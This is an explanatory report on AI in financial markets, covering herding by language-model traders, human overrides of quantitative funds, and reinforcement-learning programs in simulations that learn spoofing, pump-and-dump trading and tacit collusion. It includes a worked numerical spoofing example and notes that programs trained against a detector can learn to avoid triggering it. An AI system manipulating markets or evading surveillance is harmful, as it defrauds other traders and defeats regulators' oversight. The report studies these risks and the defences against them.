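Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England warned in June 2026 that AI agents could increase volatility in a crisis if they "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers". Breeden added that the risk would be greater if the agents' objectives drifted from the ones they were given. According to an earlier Bank of England paper, firms using similar models and data might take similar positions, but AI could also reduce herding by making investment strategies more personal (PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*).

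The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said on 1 April 2026 that firms hadn't yet deployed advanced AI in ways that posed a risk to the whole financial system (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*).

The most direct experiment suggests that language models herd less than people. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a 2009 study of financial professionals using 32 simulated traders, whose decisions averaged the answers of four models. The traders bought and sold an asset that started at a price of 50 and could turn out to be worth 0 or 100. Each could see earlier trades and received a private signal that was right 70% of the time. Before learning the signal, each trader had to say what it would do after a good signal and after a bad one. A trader that would buy in both cases, or sell in both,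 was ignoring its signal.

In the simpler version, in which everyone knew that the value had changed, the AI traders followed their signals fully in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In the second version, there was only a 15% chance that the value had changed. Traders who received a signal knew that it had, but the market maker setting the price didn't. The price therefore rose too slowly after other traders bought, and following the crowd could be profitable. The results for this version were:

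| Decision | Professionals | AI traders | AI traders guided to maximise profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the signal fully | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Followed one signal and didn't trade on the other | 20.1% | 2.6% | 21.9% |
| Made the same trade whatever the signal | 12.0% | 0% | 59.5% |
| Didn't trade whatever the signal | 16.5% | 0% | 0% |

In the third row, about half of the professionals' decisions followed the crowd, compared with about four-fifths of those made by the AI traders guided to maximise profit.

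The AI traders' apparent independence was partly a mistake. In one round, four of the six earlier traders had bought, one had sold, and the price was about 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one because it considered only the signal's 70% accuracy. Given the earlier trades, the correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought in both cases. Guiding the models to maximise profit raised their average expected payoff from 3.80 to 14.95, so trading firms would have good reason to give their agents similar guidance.

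This kind of herding isn't necessarily harmful, because earlier purchases in the experiment often carry real information, and copying them can bring the price closer to the true value. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that later models may behave differently. The four they used, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, are already old.

The experiment also doesn't test the danger Breeden described, because its traders received separate private signals and so could disagree. In the second version, three of the four models followed their signals in every decision. If a thousand such agents read the same bad news, they could all sell at once without copying one another.

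In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, Henning, Camerer and colleagues (2025) put language models in a trading game that reliably produces bubbles among people. The models mostly kept prices near the asset's true value, but their strategies varied less than people's. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) found that models in a simulated stock market stuck to whatever strategy their prompts described. Similar prompts could therefore produce similar trades, even from models that don't tend to follow the crowd.

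The Bank of England is studying the question with Germany's Bundesbank and the BIS's technology arm, the Innovation Hub. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers will compare how the two groups interpret information and allocate money, and look for conditions that make their decisions converge or diverge. They also plan to test how the agents react under stress and try ways of changing their behaviour, according to the project's poster. The project was still under way in June 2026 and had published no results.

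Project Logos concerns decisions about what to hold, so it may reveal little about crashes that unfold in seconds. The Bank could also use its simulations to explore guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. US share trading already has halts that apply whatever the cause of a fall. New halts would matter more for currencies and cryptocurrencies, which trade across many venues with no common halt.

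## When people override trading models in a crisis

A market-wide halt gives the people at each fund a few minutes to decide whether to keep following their model when trading resumes. An override is a human decision to stop, shrink or change the trades a model would have made. *Man vs. machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) describes systematic funds as having little or no daily human intervention, so overrides should be rare. Most of those that become public happen while a fund is losing money quickly.

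### Five kinds of override

Suppose the model of the $50 million fund in the earlier examples has just produced an order to sell 100,000 shares of B. Funds rarely publish their rules on who may intervene, so the last column describes common practice.

| Override | Effect on the fund | Who can usually order it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a single trade | It keeps the 100,000 shares, and the model runs as usual the next day | Portfolio manager |
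| Removing an instrument | It sells all of its B, and the model chooses among the other shares | Portfolio manager or risk department |
| Changing a parameter | A lower cap on volatility, for example, shrinks every later portfolio | Investment committee, on researchers' advice |
| Cutting leverage | It reduces every position by the same fraction | Chief investment officer or risk committee, though lenders can force it |
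| Stopping the system | It sends no new orders but keeps everything it holds | Head of trading or of risk |

A manager who ignores the model's signal to sell B replaces its forecast with her own. She needs information that isn't in the model's data, such as a takeover bid announced an hour ago. Cutting leverage keeps the model's ranking of A and B, so the person ordering it only has to believe that the fund might not survive further losses. Clients can intervene too. Hedge fund investors can withdraw their money, usually after weeks or months of notice, and robo-adviser clients can sell on any trading day.

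### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, funds that used models to pick shares lost heavily for three days, although the wider market rose slightly on the first two of those days. The press reported month-to-date losses of 5% to 30% at some of the most consistently profitable quantitative funds.

Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007). Each day, the strategy buys the American shares that did worst the day before and sells short the ones that did best, in equal dollar amounts. It makes money when those moves reverse.

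The strategy's average return had fallen from 0.57% a day in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006, as investors put more money into pursuing the same profits. By 2006, a fund needed leverage of about 8:1 to earn the return that 2:1 had produced in 1998. At 8:1, a fund with $100 million of capital buys $400 million of shares and sells $400 million short. The last column, calculated from the daily returns, shows how such a fund performed.

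| Day | Return at 2:1 | Return at 8:1 | Fund's value at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% | $95.4 million |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% | $84.6 million |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% | $74.9 million |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% | $92.6 million |

Khandani and Lo report a loss of only 1.72% for the week because they add the daily returns and include a small gain on Monday. Compounding the returns gives a larger loss. A fund that keeps its leverage at 8:1 has to shrink its positions as it loses money, so such a fund went into Friday's rebound with positions a quarter smaller than on Monday.

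Managers who cut further than that did better or worse depending on the day they did it. The next table shows the fund's value on Friday evening if its manager halved or closed every position at the end of an earlier day. Without intervention, the fund was worth $92.6 million.

| Evening of the override | Halved every position | Closed every position |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | $94.9 million | $95.4 million |
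| Wednesday | $89.2 million | $84.6 million |
| Thursday | $83.8 million | $74.9 million |

Only the Tuesday overrides beat doing nothing, and on Tuesday evening the fund was down less than 5%, which would have alarmed few managers. A rule set in advance to halve positions after a 10% loss would not have triggered until Wednesday. The table also makes the overrides look better than they were, because it ignores trading costs and the effect of the fund's own sales on prices. But nobody knew on Thursday evening that prices would rebound. The fund that held on would have had $66 million left after another day like Thursday, if its lenders hadn't closed its positions first.

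Khandani and Lo think at least one large fund or trading desk sold a similar portfolio in a hurry, perhaps to meet margin calls on mortgage investments. In their account, other funds that held many of the same shares lost money and cut their own positions, which caused much of Thursday's loss. They call these cuts "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous". Their later study, *What happened to the quants in August 2007? Evidence from factors and transactions data*, traces one burst of selling to between the open and 1 p.m. on Monday 6 August. It also finds signs that market makers withdrew money starting on 8 August, which left fewer buyers. The evidence is all indirect, and they couldn't tell whether the first seller was forced to sell or chose to.

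They use a thought experiment to show why the decision was so hard. Suppose several large funds buy every share with an odd identification number and sell short every share with an even one. The strategy is worthless, but if one of the funds has to close its positions quickly, all the others lose money. A manager therefore can't tell from such a loss whether her model's forecasts are good. On Wednesday evening, she should have sold if her model had stopped working and held on if another fund was selling, but she would have seen the same losses in both cases.

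Her risk model was little help. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer said the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", which in practice means its risk estimate was wrong. Khandani and Lo argue that a popular strategy creates a risk that doesn't appear in past prices until somebody has to sell.

### What Renaissance did

Renaissance Technologies, an experienced quantitative manager founded by the mathematician James Simons, faced this decision in August 2007. Its Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund had lost 8.7% that month when Simons wrote to its outside investors on the 9th, according to a Bloomberg report reposted in makloda's *RenTec's Quant Equity Fund down 8.7% for August* (2007). He blamed "a large wave of de-leveraging" by similar funds.

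Medallion, the fund Renaissance Technologies runs for its own staff, lost almost $1 billion, about a fifth of its value, within days. The Reformed Broker's *The Billion-Dollar Lesson* (2016) quotes a profile of the firm in which executives were about to start selling positions when the market rebounded. But according to Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market*, founder Jim Simons did order staff to cut positions, over the objections of colleagues who wanted to trust the models. Some employees later complained that this had cost the fund profits, and Simons replied that he would do the same again.

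Medallion ended 2007 up 85.9%, as The Reformed Broker also notes, so the override, if it happened, cost less than the models earned. Simons's decision is easier to defend than its result, because he didn't know why the fund was losing money and a few more days like that could have ended it, while a fund that sells too early can buy again. But on either account, the people who knew these models best were ready to override them close to the bottom.

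### From 2020 to 2026

The pandemic is the best argument for intervening. American shares fell 34% between 19 February and 23 March 2020, and no model had data on governments closing much of the world economy. Bridgewater's flagship fund had lost about 20% for the year by mid-March. Its founder, Ray Dalio, told the *Financial Times* that the firm had kept its positions because it didn't think it had an edge in trading the virus, and that in retrospect it should have cut all its risk.

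Renaissance told clients that its fund for outside investors had too little protection against falling prices in March 2020, then too much during the rebound because its models had overcompensated. The fund lost about a fifth of its value that year, while the firm's Medallion fund reportedly gained about 76%. Trading speed may explain part of the gap. A 2007 Bloomberg profile reports that Medallion replaced its holdings dozens of times a year, while the outside fund kept positions for months or longer.

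The tariff shock of April 2025 reversed too quickly for many people or models to respond well. The S&P 500 fell about 12% in the four trading days after President Trump announced new tariffs on 2 April, then rose 9.5% on 9 April, when he paused most of them. Anyone who cut positions on the evening of the 8th missed the rebound. Trend followers had a poor year, and Mannix (2025), in *Trend followers search for answers after a year to forget*, points to their vulnerability to reversals. A person could see that one announcement might undo the fall, a possibility that trend-following rules ignore, but couldn't know when the announcement would come.

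Goldman Sachs estimated that systematic share funds lost about 4% between early June and late July that year. Because the losses were gradual, managers had weeks to act, unlike in 2007, but there was no single day when something had clearly gone wrong. By October, when they were losing money again, such funds were still up about 11% for the year, according to *Systematic Funds in the Red*.

Investors in Renaissance's outside fund again benefited from patience in 2026. News Anyway's *Quant Hedge Funds July Outperformance Laid Bare as Rivals Stumble* (2026), citing a person close to the firm, reports that the fund gained 9.2% in July and was then up 4.5% for the year. By those figures it was down about 4% at the end of June, and a frustrated investor who left then would have missed the July gain.

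People also traded badly around the American midterm elections that November. Many hedge funds cut their positions before the vote, bought during Wednesday's rally and lost money when prices plunged on Thursday, according to a Goldman Sachs note quoted in CNA's *Tech selloff wipes out hedge fund gains, prompting risk cuts and layoffs* (2026).

Automated rules can also lead funds to sell at low prices. Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility* reported on 25 November that funds which cut positions when volatility rises had sold about $400 billion of shares since mid-October. Trend followers were still betting on falling American share indexes after prices had begun to recover. Overriding the rules to stop those sales might have helped, but only if the override was better timed than the rules.

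Many multi-strategy funds, which divide their money among separate teams, automate the decision to sell after losses. A team that loses 5% must start selling, and the fund may close a team that loses more than 7.5%, according to Hindustan Times' *Lessons from a miserable month for hedge funds*. Such limits spare a tired manager from making the decision during a crisis. But if many teams hold the same shares, they reach the limit together, and their sales push other teams over it. Goldman Sachs data in Portfolio's *Évek óta nem látott roppanás a tőzsdéken, világszerte megütötték a kedvelt alapokat* (2026) suggest that losses have become more closely linked. By mid-October 2026, there had been three days that year on which all three main types of hedge fund lost more than 0.8%. There were no such days between the start of the pandemic and the end of 2025.

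### Evidence on whether overrides help

People who favour overrides argue that a model can't account for an event missing from its data, but a person can. Opponents reply that people usually act after the losses, when prices already reflect the news. Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different overrides. A manager who sold airline shares in February 2020 because governments might close borders was using information her model lacked. One who sold in late March because her fund was down 20% was reacting to prices her model already had.

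In the best-known comparison of funds, Harvey and colleagues found that systematic hedge funds and discretionary ones, where people choose the trades, performed similarly between 1996 and 2014 after adjusting for risk. LeCompte, in *The Value of Fund Manager Discretion?*, summarises an earlier draft that covered 9,137 funds. Among macro funds, the systematic ones earned 4.9% a year beyond what their risks explained, and the discretionary ones 1.6%. Among share funds, the figures were 1.1% and 1.2%.

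The study by Harvey and colleagues doesn't measure overrides directly, because a systematic fund's returns already include any interventions by its staff. The published version discloses that Harvey has advised Man Group, which sells systematic funds, since 2005. The results suggest that always using a person's judgement instead of a model brings no general advantage, though judgement could still be valuable on a few days a decade.

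Experiments help to explain why people override models too often. In a 2015 study, the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to make forecasts, such as predicting business students' performance from their application data. Participants could bet on their own forecasts or on a statistical model's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform them. A trading model that is right 51% of the time still makes mistakes almost half the time, so its users have many chances to lose faith in it.

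In a follow-up published in 2018, far more people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts, even if only by a couple of points. Their forecasts were also better because they relied on the model more. A fund could copy this by letting managers change any position by up to a tenth. But the experiments involved a stable task and small prizes, so they are weak evidence of how managers would behave in a crash that might bankrupt the fund.

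There is little direct evidence on robo-adviser clients who intervene, but an example shows what they risk. The client with $40,000, 70% of it in shares, would have had $30,480 after a 34% fall if her bonds kept their value. If she sold her shares then and bought them back once prices had fully recovered, she would still have $30,480. If she had left the program alone, it would have sold $2,856 of bonds to buy shares near the bottom, and she would have had about $41,500 after the recovery. Selling would have been the right decision if prices had kept falling and she needed the money soon.

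### Time, understanding and positions that can be sold

Someone overriding a model needs time to act. Knight Capital's staff had 45 minutes and made things worse, so at that speed a person can do little more than stop the system. A fund that holds shares for months has days to decide.

She also needs to understand why the fund is losing money, and in August 2007 she couldn't have learned that from the fund's own records. The fund could measure in advance how much its holdings overlap with a typical quantitative portfolio, so that she would at least know another fund's sales might be the cause. Finding the cause is even harder when a machine-learning model chose the positions, because she may not know why the fund owns them.

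Finally, somebody has to buy what she sells. Suppose the $100 million fund spreads its $800 million of long and short positions evenly over 400 shares, each with $50 million of daily trading. To halve its positions, it must trade $1 million of each share, which it can do easily because that is only 2% of a day's volume. If twenty similar funds do this on the same day, their trades will equal 40% of a day's volume, and prices will move sharply against all of them. Khandani and Lo suspect that the 2007 losses would have been larger and the recovery much slower if the funds had held privately traded contracts instead of listed shares.

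## Market manipulation learned by reinforcement-learning traders

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and reward, without worked examples of the right action. If the reward is profit, the program can learn a strategy that nobody at the firm would have agreed to write. People usually override a trading model because it is losing money, so they have less reason to investigate one that makes money illegally.

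### Spoofing and trade-based manipulation

Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, so that others misread supply or demand. Suppose buyers are bidding for 300 shares at $9.99, 400 at $9.98 and 600 at $9.97, and sellers are offering 800 shares at $10.01 and above. If a trader who bought 1,000 shares at $10.00 sells them all at once, she receives $9,980 and loses $20.

Instead she adds a bid for 5,000 shares at $9.98. The book now shows 6,300 shares wanted and 800 for sale. Programs that predict prices from this imbalance raise their own bids, say to $10.04. She sells them her 1,000 shares for $10,040, cancels the big bid and gains $40. When the price drops back to $10.00, the buyers have lost $40. Her main risk is that someone sells heavily before she cancels, leaving her with up to 5,000 more shares. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) describe a similar tactic, layering,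 in which the trader places many orders on one side of the book.

Trade-based manipulation uses orders that are executed. It can be profitable when several small trades move the price further than one large trade of the same total size. Suppose buying 100 shares raises the price by one cent, a 400-share trade moves it by only two cents, and each trade executes halfway between the old and new prices. A trader buys 100 shares four times, which lifts the price from $10.00 to $10.04 at an average cost of $10.02. She then sells all 400 in one trade at $10.03 and makes $4. If price moves were proportional to trade size, her sale would push the price back to $10.00 and she would break even. A two-cent spread would cost her $8 and turn the profit into a loss, so this kind of pump-and-dump also requires very low trading costs.

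### How a reward for profit leads there

Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, keeps a score Q for every action in every situation. After each action, the program updates one score:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the situation, a is the action taken, r is the reward, and s′ is the situation that follows. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the best score available in that next situation. The learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the score, and γ sets how much later rewards count.

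Suppose a program is in the spoofer's position, with γ at 0.99 and α at 0.1. Selling at once loses $20, so that action's score falls from zero to −$2 on the first try and approaches −$20 with repetition. Placing the big bid costs $1 but lets the program then sell for a $40 gain. With enough practice, the score for placing the bid approaches −1 + 0.99 × 40, or $38.60, so the program bids before it sells. If a bid sometimes trades and leaves it with unwanted shares, it learns from those losses to cancel sooner. In the pump-and-dump example, the early purchases likewise get high scores because of the sale that follows.

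Each of these actions is legal by itself, and the update rule has no term for what an order is meant to do.

### Learned spoofing in simulated markets

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015), an early study, calculates the incentive to spoof in a model that gives the trading program spoofing as a ready-made action, so the program doesn't have to discover it. The market is a small grid whose squares are levels of portfolio growth. The trader moves towards the best square, but one square is blocked because too few people are trading that contract. Spoofing shifts the block. The trader loses one point for most moves and earns one for reaching the best square.

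The researchers computed the best action in every square and found that spoofing was among the best in most squares. From one square, it reached the goal in two moves instead of four. Spoofing remained among the best actions even when it worked only one time in ten. When the researchers raised the cost of each spoofing action to 4.53 points, only honest actions remained optimal. But this added cost acts as a fine on every spoof, and a real regulator catches only some. If a regulator caught one in a hundred, the fine would have to be about 350 points to add the same average cost.

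Spoofing also depends on other traders using the order book to predict prices. Wang and Wellman's *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* simulated a market where some traders did this and others ignored the book, and a scripted spoofer could mislead only the first group. *Get Real* (2019) explains that these traders use recent orders to estimate how likely an order at each price is to trade. A fuller version of *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, by Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), found that they also help prices reflect a share's value, so prices would become less accurate if everyone ignored the book to prevent spoofing. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that spoofing was much less profitable in simulated markets with plenty of waiting orders.

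In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) had a program learn a trading strategy by trial and error in a simulated market. The market has 500 traders who place random orders around a private valuation, 500 who trade when the price strays from their own estimate of value, and ten fast traders who predict prices from the order book. The program receives a few yes-or-no inputs, such as whether it owns shares and whether it has open orders. It can buy immediately, bid slightly below the market, refresh its bids, cancel them, sell, or do nothing. Its reward is realised profit minus a small cost for each message to the exchange. Byrd trained it by Q-learning for ten simulated days, then tested it for ten more.

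Byrd also trained a detector on examples of deliberate spoofing. It reads 20 consecutive order messages and gives a score between 0 and 1. The last column below shows the product of his averages for each fast trader.

| Trader | Detector score | Its profit per day | Combined result of the ten fast traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest rule | 0.000 | $517 | −$13,000 |
| Learner that can only buy, sell or wait | 0.000 | $405 | −$14,000 |
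| Hand-written spoofing rule | 0.842 | $48,627 | −$1.4 million |
| Learner with all six actions | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$7.0 million |
| Same learner, with a penalty for spoofing | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$0.8 million |

The learner with all six actions adopted spoofing, although its reward had no term for it. It kept less than 1% of what the fast traders lost, and most of the rest went to the slower traders, whom the fast ones normally exploit. The spoofing probably wouldn't keep working in a real market, because a firm losing millions a day would stop trusting the order book, whereas Byrd's fast traders follow fixed rules and don't adapt.

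Byrd had also checked in advance that a hand-written spoofer could profit with the same six actions. His experiment shows that rewarding a program for profit is enough to make it choose spoofing when its available actions allow it and the strategy works. The experiment gives less evidence about whether a program with thousands of possible orders would discover the strategy on its own.

Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating*, derive the conditions under which a market maker's learning algorithm comes to manipulate the order book, and argue that the result holds for any such algorithm. Market makers that are less averse to inventory risk manipulate more often. They conclude that conditions on Nasdaq are conducive to this kind of learning, but this does not show that any particular firm's program manipulates the market.

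### Learned pump-and-dump

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) tested trade-based manipulation in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* In their market, a trade ten times as large moves the price only about 1.26 times as far, which makes a profitable round trip possible. The program trades over 21 steps, must start and end with no shares, and receives only its holding, the time and the current price as inputs. One neural network chooses the size of each trade, and a second learns to score those choices. After 500 training rounds, the program bought for 20 steps and sold everything in the last.

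Whether this was profitable depended on how much prices moved by chance. With volatility set to match Microsoft's shares in April 2018, no method made a statistically significant profit over 1,000 test rounds, not even one that knew the market's exact formula. With volatility about a sixth as large, the learner made a small but significant profit, while a conventional optimiser that knew the form of the formula but had to estimate its parameters from 500 simulated orders lost money. With 5,000 orders and even lower volatility, the optimiser did better than the learner.

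In this model, noise makes the learner's gain harder to detect but does not remove it. If the average gain stayed the same at Microsoft's volatility, about 30,000 round trips would be needed to distinguish it from luck. Each round trip lasts 0.39 of a trading day in the researchers' calibration, so this would take more than 45 years in one stock, or about five weeks in 500 unrelated stocks at once.

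The reward makes it harder to say that the program discovered pump-and-dump trading. At each step, the program earns the price times the quantity it buys, minus a trading cost, so the reward favours buying regardless of what happens later. Tsaknaki and colleagues note that reversing the sign makes the program sell first instead. Because the rules force the program to close its position at the end, simply buying at every step already produces the trading pattern of a pump-and-dump. Rewarding only the cash left at the end would better test whether the program can discover the strategy.

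### Tacit collusion between traders

Several trading programs can also raise their profits by competing less aggressively with one another, even without an agreement. Economists often study this with a model by Albert Kyle, in which informed traders know what a share is worth, other people trade at random, and a market maker who sees only the total of all orders sets the price.

Suppose two informed traders know that a share is worth $1 more than its current price. If they compete, each buys 707 shares, the price rises by 67 cents, and each makes $236 on average. If each buys only 530 shares, the price rises by 50 cents and each makes $265. But one of them could then make $298 by buying 795 shares while the other still buys 530 and makes only $199, so a cartel normally lasts only if its members punish cheating.

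*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) replaces informed traders with reinforcement-learning programs that each try to maximise their own profit. The programs earned profits above the competitive level. One of the two mechanisms the paper identifies is a price trigger, which the programs learn when there is little random trading and many investors don't react to information. They trade cautiously until the price moves so far that someone must have traded harder, and then they all trade harder for a while.

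Otherwise, the cause is what the researchers call over-pruning bias. A large order has a wider range of outcomes than a small one, so it is more likely to get a very low score by bad luck. The program then stops trying large orders and never learns that the score was wrong. An earlier version of the study by Dou and colleagues attributed the damage to "artificial intelligence and stupidity". In both cases, prices reflect less of what informed traders know. The paper was under revision for the *American Economic Review* in July 2025, according to Dou's web page.

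Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, looked for punishment among execution algorithms. Two programs each sold 100 shares over ten steps, and every sale lowered the price for both. Each was rewarded only for its own proceeds and had access to past prices and its own trades, but not the other's trades. In all ten training runs, both sold more slowly at first than the competitive benchmark and ended with lower costs.

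The researchers then forced one program to make a different first trade, which would have increased its profit if the other program had carried on as before. The other program sold faster over the next four steps. In all 10,000 paired tests, the first program lost more from this response than it had gained from the changed trade. The response cost the other program almost nothing on average, although gentler and more profitable responses were available. But random price moves in this market are practically zero, so each program's trades can be inferred from the price. The extra selling was also tiny, about a tenth of a share or less at each step, which traders could hardly notice in a real market.

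Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, got a different result with language models. They copied a running simulation, forced one trader to cheat in the copy, and compared how its rival behaved in the two versions. They first checked that the test could detect punishment by running it on models told to punish.

In the Kyle market, a small language model trained against copies of itself earned about 1.15 times the competitive profit, as much as a cartel would. But its rival didn't react to cheating, and the model traded the same way when it had no rival. It had learned to order the number in its prompt, which happened to be close to what a cartel would order in that market. Untrained models, including GPT-5.5, earned competitive profits or less, and none punished a cheater unless told to. Some ignored the volume of other trading, so the same model could look highly competitive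 in a quiet market and collusive in a busy one.

In a separate game about setting shop prices, Tran and Yu did get some models to enforce high prices. Models trained against a rival that kept undercutting them learned to match its cuts. In four of nine runs, pairs of these models kept prices high in a way that made a 10% cut unprofitable. The models are small and the markets simple, and Tran and Yu warn against treating their results as evidence that deployed systems are safe.

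### Is it only poor learning?

Aaron Brown objected to the word "collusion". In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), he asked how there can be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. A more technical objection is that many of these programs learn badly. A program that stops exploring too early may get stuck at a cautious strategy, and its profits then look like a cartel's although nobody is enforcing collusion.

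Tran and Yu found good evidence that Q-learning traders can restrain their trading like a cartel without punishing cheaters. With normal noise, the programs' trading was 86% of the way from competition to a cartel, but when one cheated, its rivals never reacted and the cheating was profitable. Programs that considered only the current period, and so couldn't be deterred by future punishment, traded even less. The effect disappeared when the programs also updated the scores of actions they hadn't taken.

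Dou and colleagues can reply that poor learning was one of their two mechanisms, and that other investors lose the same amount whichever applies. Koulouris and Campajola answer the objection more directly. Their programs tried trades on both sides of the competitive quantity at every step, and their joint costs came close to the competitive level many times during training, which makes it harder to argue that the programs never encountered competition. Q-learning programs also clearly punish cheaters in the shop-price game.

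If the programs make high profits because they have learned badly, a rival with a better algorithm can make money by trading more, and those profits should shrink as firms improve their software. If profits are high because the programs punish cheating, better software may not reduce them. The evidence so far favours poor learning where prices are noisy, as they are in most real trading, but punishment remains possible where prices clearly reveal what a rival did.

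### Who intends what a model learned?

Since 2010 the US Commodity Exchange Act has banned spoofing, which it defines as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid ...". Traders often cancel orders for legitimate reasons, as when a market maker updates its quotes, so the offence depends on intent. Byrd points out that, under CFTC guidance, reckless trading doesn't count as spoofing, so a firm whose program learned to spoof by accident may not have broken the ban. The firm could still be liable under a separate CFTC rule against fraud and manipulation, which does cover reckless conduct.

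In the best-known cases, people designed the strategy. In 2011 Michael Coscia, who ran Panther Energy Trading, hired a programmer to write software that placed a small order on one side of a futures market and large orders on the other, then cancelled the large ones within a fraction of a second. The programmer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders as decoys. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of Coscia's small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. In 2015 he became the first person convicted by a US jury under the ban on spoofing. He received a three-year prison sentence and lost his appeal in 2017.

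Navinder Sarao, the London trader whom prosecutors linked to the 2010 flash crash, pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing. His customised software kept large sell orders a few price levels away from the best offer and moved them as the price moved. Prosecutors also charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written one of Sarao's tools. In 2019 the judge threw out one charge, the jury couldn't agree on the others, and prosecutors dropped the case.

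In these cases prosecutors could find the software's purpose in its code or ask the person who wrote it. A learned strategy might produce the same order records as Coscia's without being instructed to. Training lowers the program's score for placing a bid whenever that bid trades and loses money, so the scores come close to a purpose. But a program isn't a legal person, and prosecutors would have to show that someone at the firm had the intent.

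The staff's knowledge would probably decide most cases. A developer who rewards profit, tests carefully and finds nothing has no intent to cancel anything. A manager who receives an alert that 99.9% of the program's large orders never trade, and leaves it running because it is profitable, is in a much worse position. A developer who trains a program in a market full of gullible traders, hoping it will learn to fool them, is closer still to Coscia. No US court seems to have ruled on any of these situations. The first developer looks very hard to prosecute, given that Thakkar's jury couldn't agree about him even though his company had written a tool for a known spoofer.

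The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation avoids part of the problem because it defines manipulation largely by effect, including orders likely to give false or misleading signals. A regulator can therefore act without proving that anyone planned the manipulation. Tacit collusion raises a similar difficulty in both places, because competition law mainly targets agreements and the programs in these studies never made one.

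### No documented live case

All the evidence that programs learn to manipulate or collude in financial markets comes from simulations. No regulator, court or researcher seems to have documented a live case in which a trading program learned manipulation that nobody designed. According to Byrd, the CFTC filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including a record $920 million settlement. That settlement was with JPMorgan and concerned human traders.

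This absence is only weak reassurance. Public data don't show who placed each order, so outsiders can't reconstruct one trader's sequence of bids and cancellations. Regulators can, but they would also need the program's training history to tell a learned strategy from a designed one. Collusion would be even harder to detect, because it consists of trading less. But the surveys and company disclosures suggest that most firms use machine learning to forecast prices or volumes, and a program that only forecasts can't learn to place and cancel decoys.

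### Penalties, surveillance and tests

The simplest remedy is to remove the actions that manipulation requires. When Byrd's learner could only buy, sell or wait, it couldn't spoof, but it earned $405 a day instead of $61,764. A market maker can't work without cancelling orders, so this remedy suits only some programs.

A reward penalty leaves the learner's available actions unchanged but reduces the reward for manipulation. Byrd multiplied the learner's profit on each winning trade by one minus the detector's score, so a sale that the detector rated 0.9 earned a tenth of its normal reward. The learner's average detector score fell from 0.755 to 0.072, and its occasional huge losses disappeared. It still earned about 40 times as much as the honest rule, which Byrd takes as evidence that a program can earn a good profit without spoofing. But the ten fast traders still lost about 60 times as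 much to the learner as to the honest rule, so it was probably still moving prices against them. Byrd acknowledges that a penalty works only on behaviour the detector recognises.

Firms can also run a detector on live orders, and EU rules already require algorithmic trading firms to have automated surveillance for manipulation. In about 522,000 simulated sequences, Byrd's chosen detector raised 36 false alarms and missed one case of spoofing. All the spoofing came from variations on a single design, so detection would be much harder in real markets. Training a program against a detector can also teach it to avoid triggering the detector, so an absence of alerts is weak evidence on its own that the program isn't manipulating the market.

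Testing a trading program before use requires a simulated market whose traders react to its orders. A firm could measure how often the program's large and small orders are filled, the comparison that counted against Coscia, and repeat the test after every retraining. To test for collusion, it could use Tran and Yu's method of forcing one trader to cheat in a copy of the market. They acknowledge that the method only works if the market can be copied, so a live exchange would need a realistic replica.

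Exchanges could make manipulation less rewarding for anyone who tries it. Wang and colleagues tested changes to market rules and to how traders read the order book, and found conditions under which these changes may deter spoofing and leave traders better off.

Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose combining several of these controls in four layers. Software beside each model would block forbidden behaviour within milliseconds, the firm would monitor all its models together, regulators would run their own programs across many firms, and independent auditors would check the results. They support the design with a case study of spoofing among trading programs rather than a trial at a working firm. The regulators' layer matters most for collusion, because two colluding programs at different firms can each look merely cautious to their own supervisors.

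## BlackRock's Aladdin and shared investment infrastructure

Fast trading firms mostly write their own programs, but many pension funds, insurers and fund managers rent the software that measures their risk, checks their orders and records their trades. The best-known such system is Aladdin, owned by BlackRock, the world's largest investment manager. BlackRock built it in the late 1980s as a risk tool for its own staff and later sold it to other investors, including direct competitors. A fault in Aladdin could affect many investors on the same day, whereas the fault behind Knight's router failure was in one firm's servers.

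### From holdings to recorded trade

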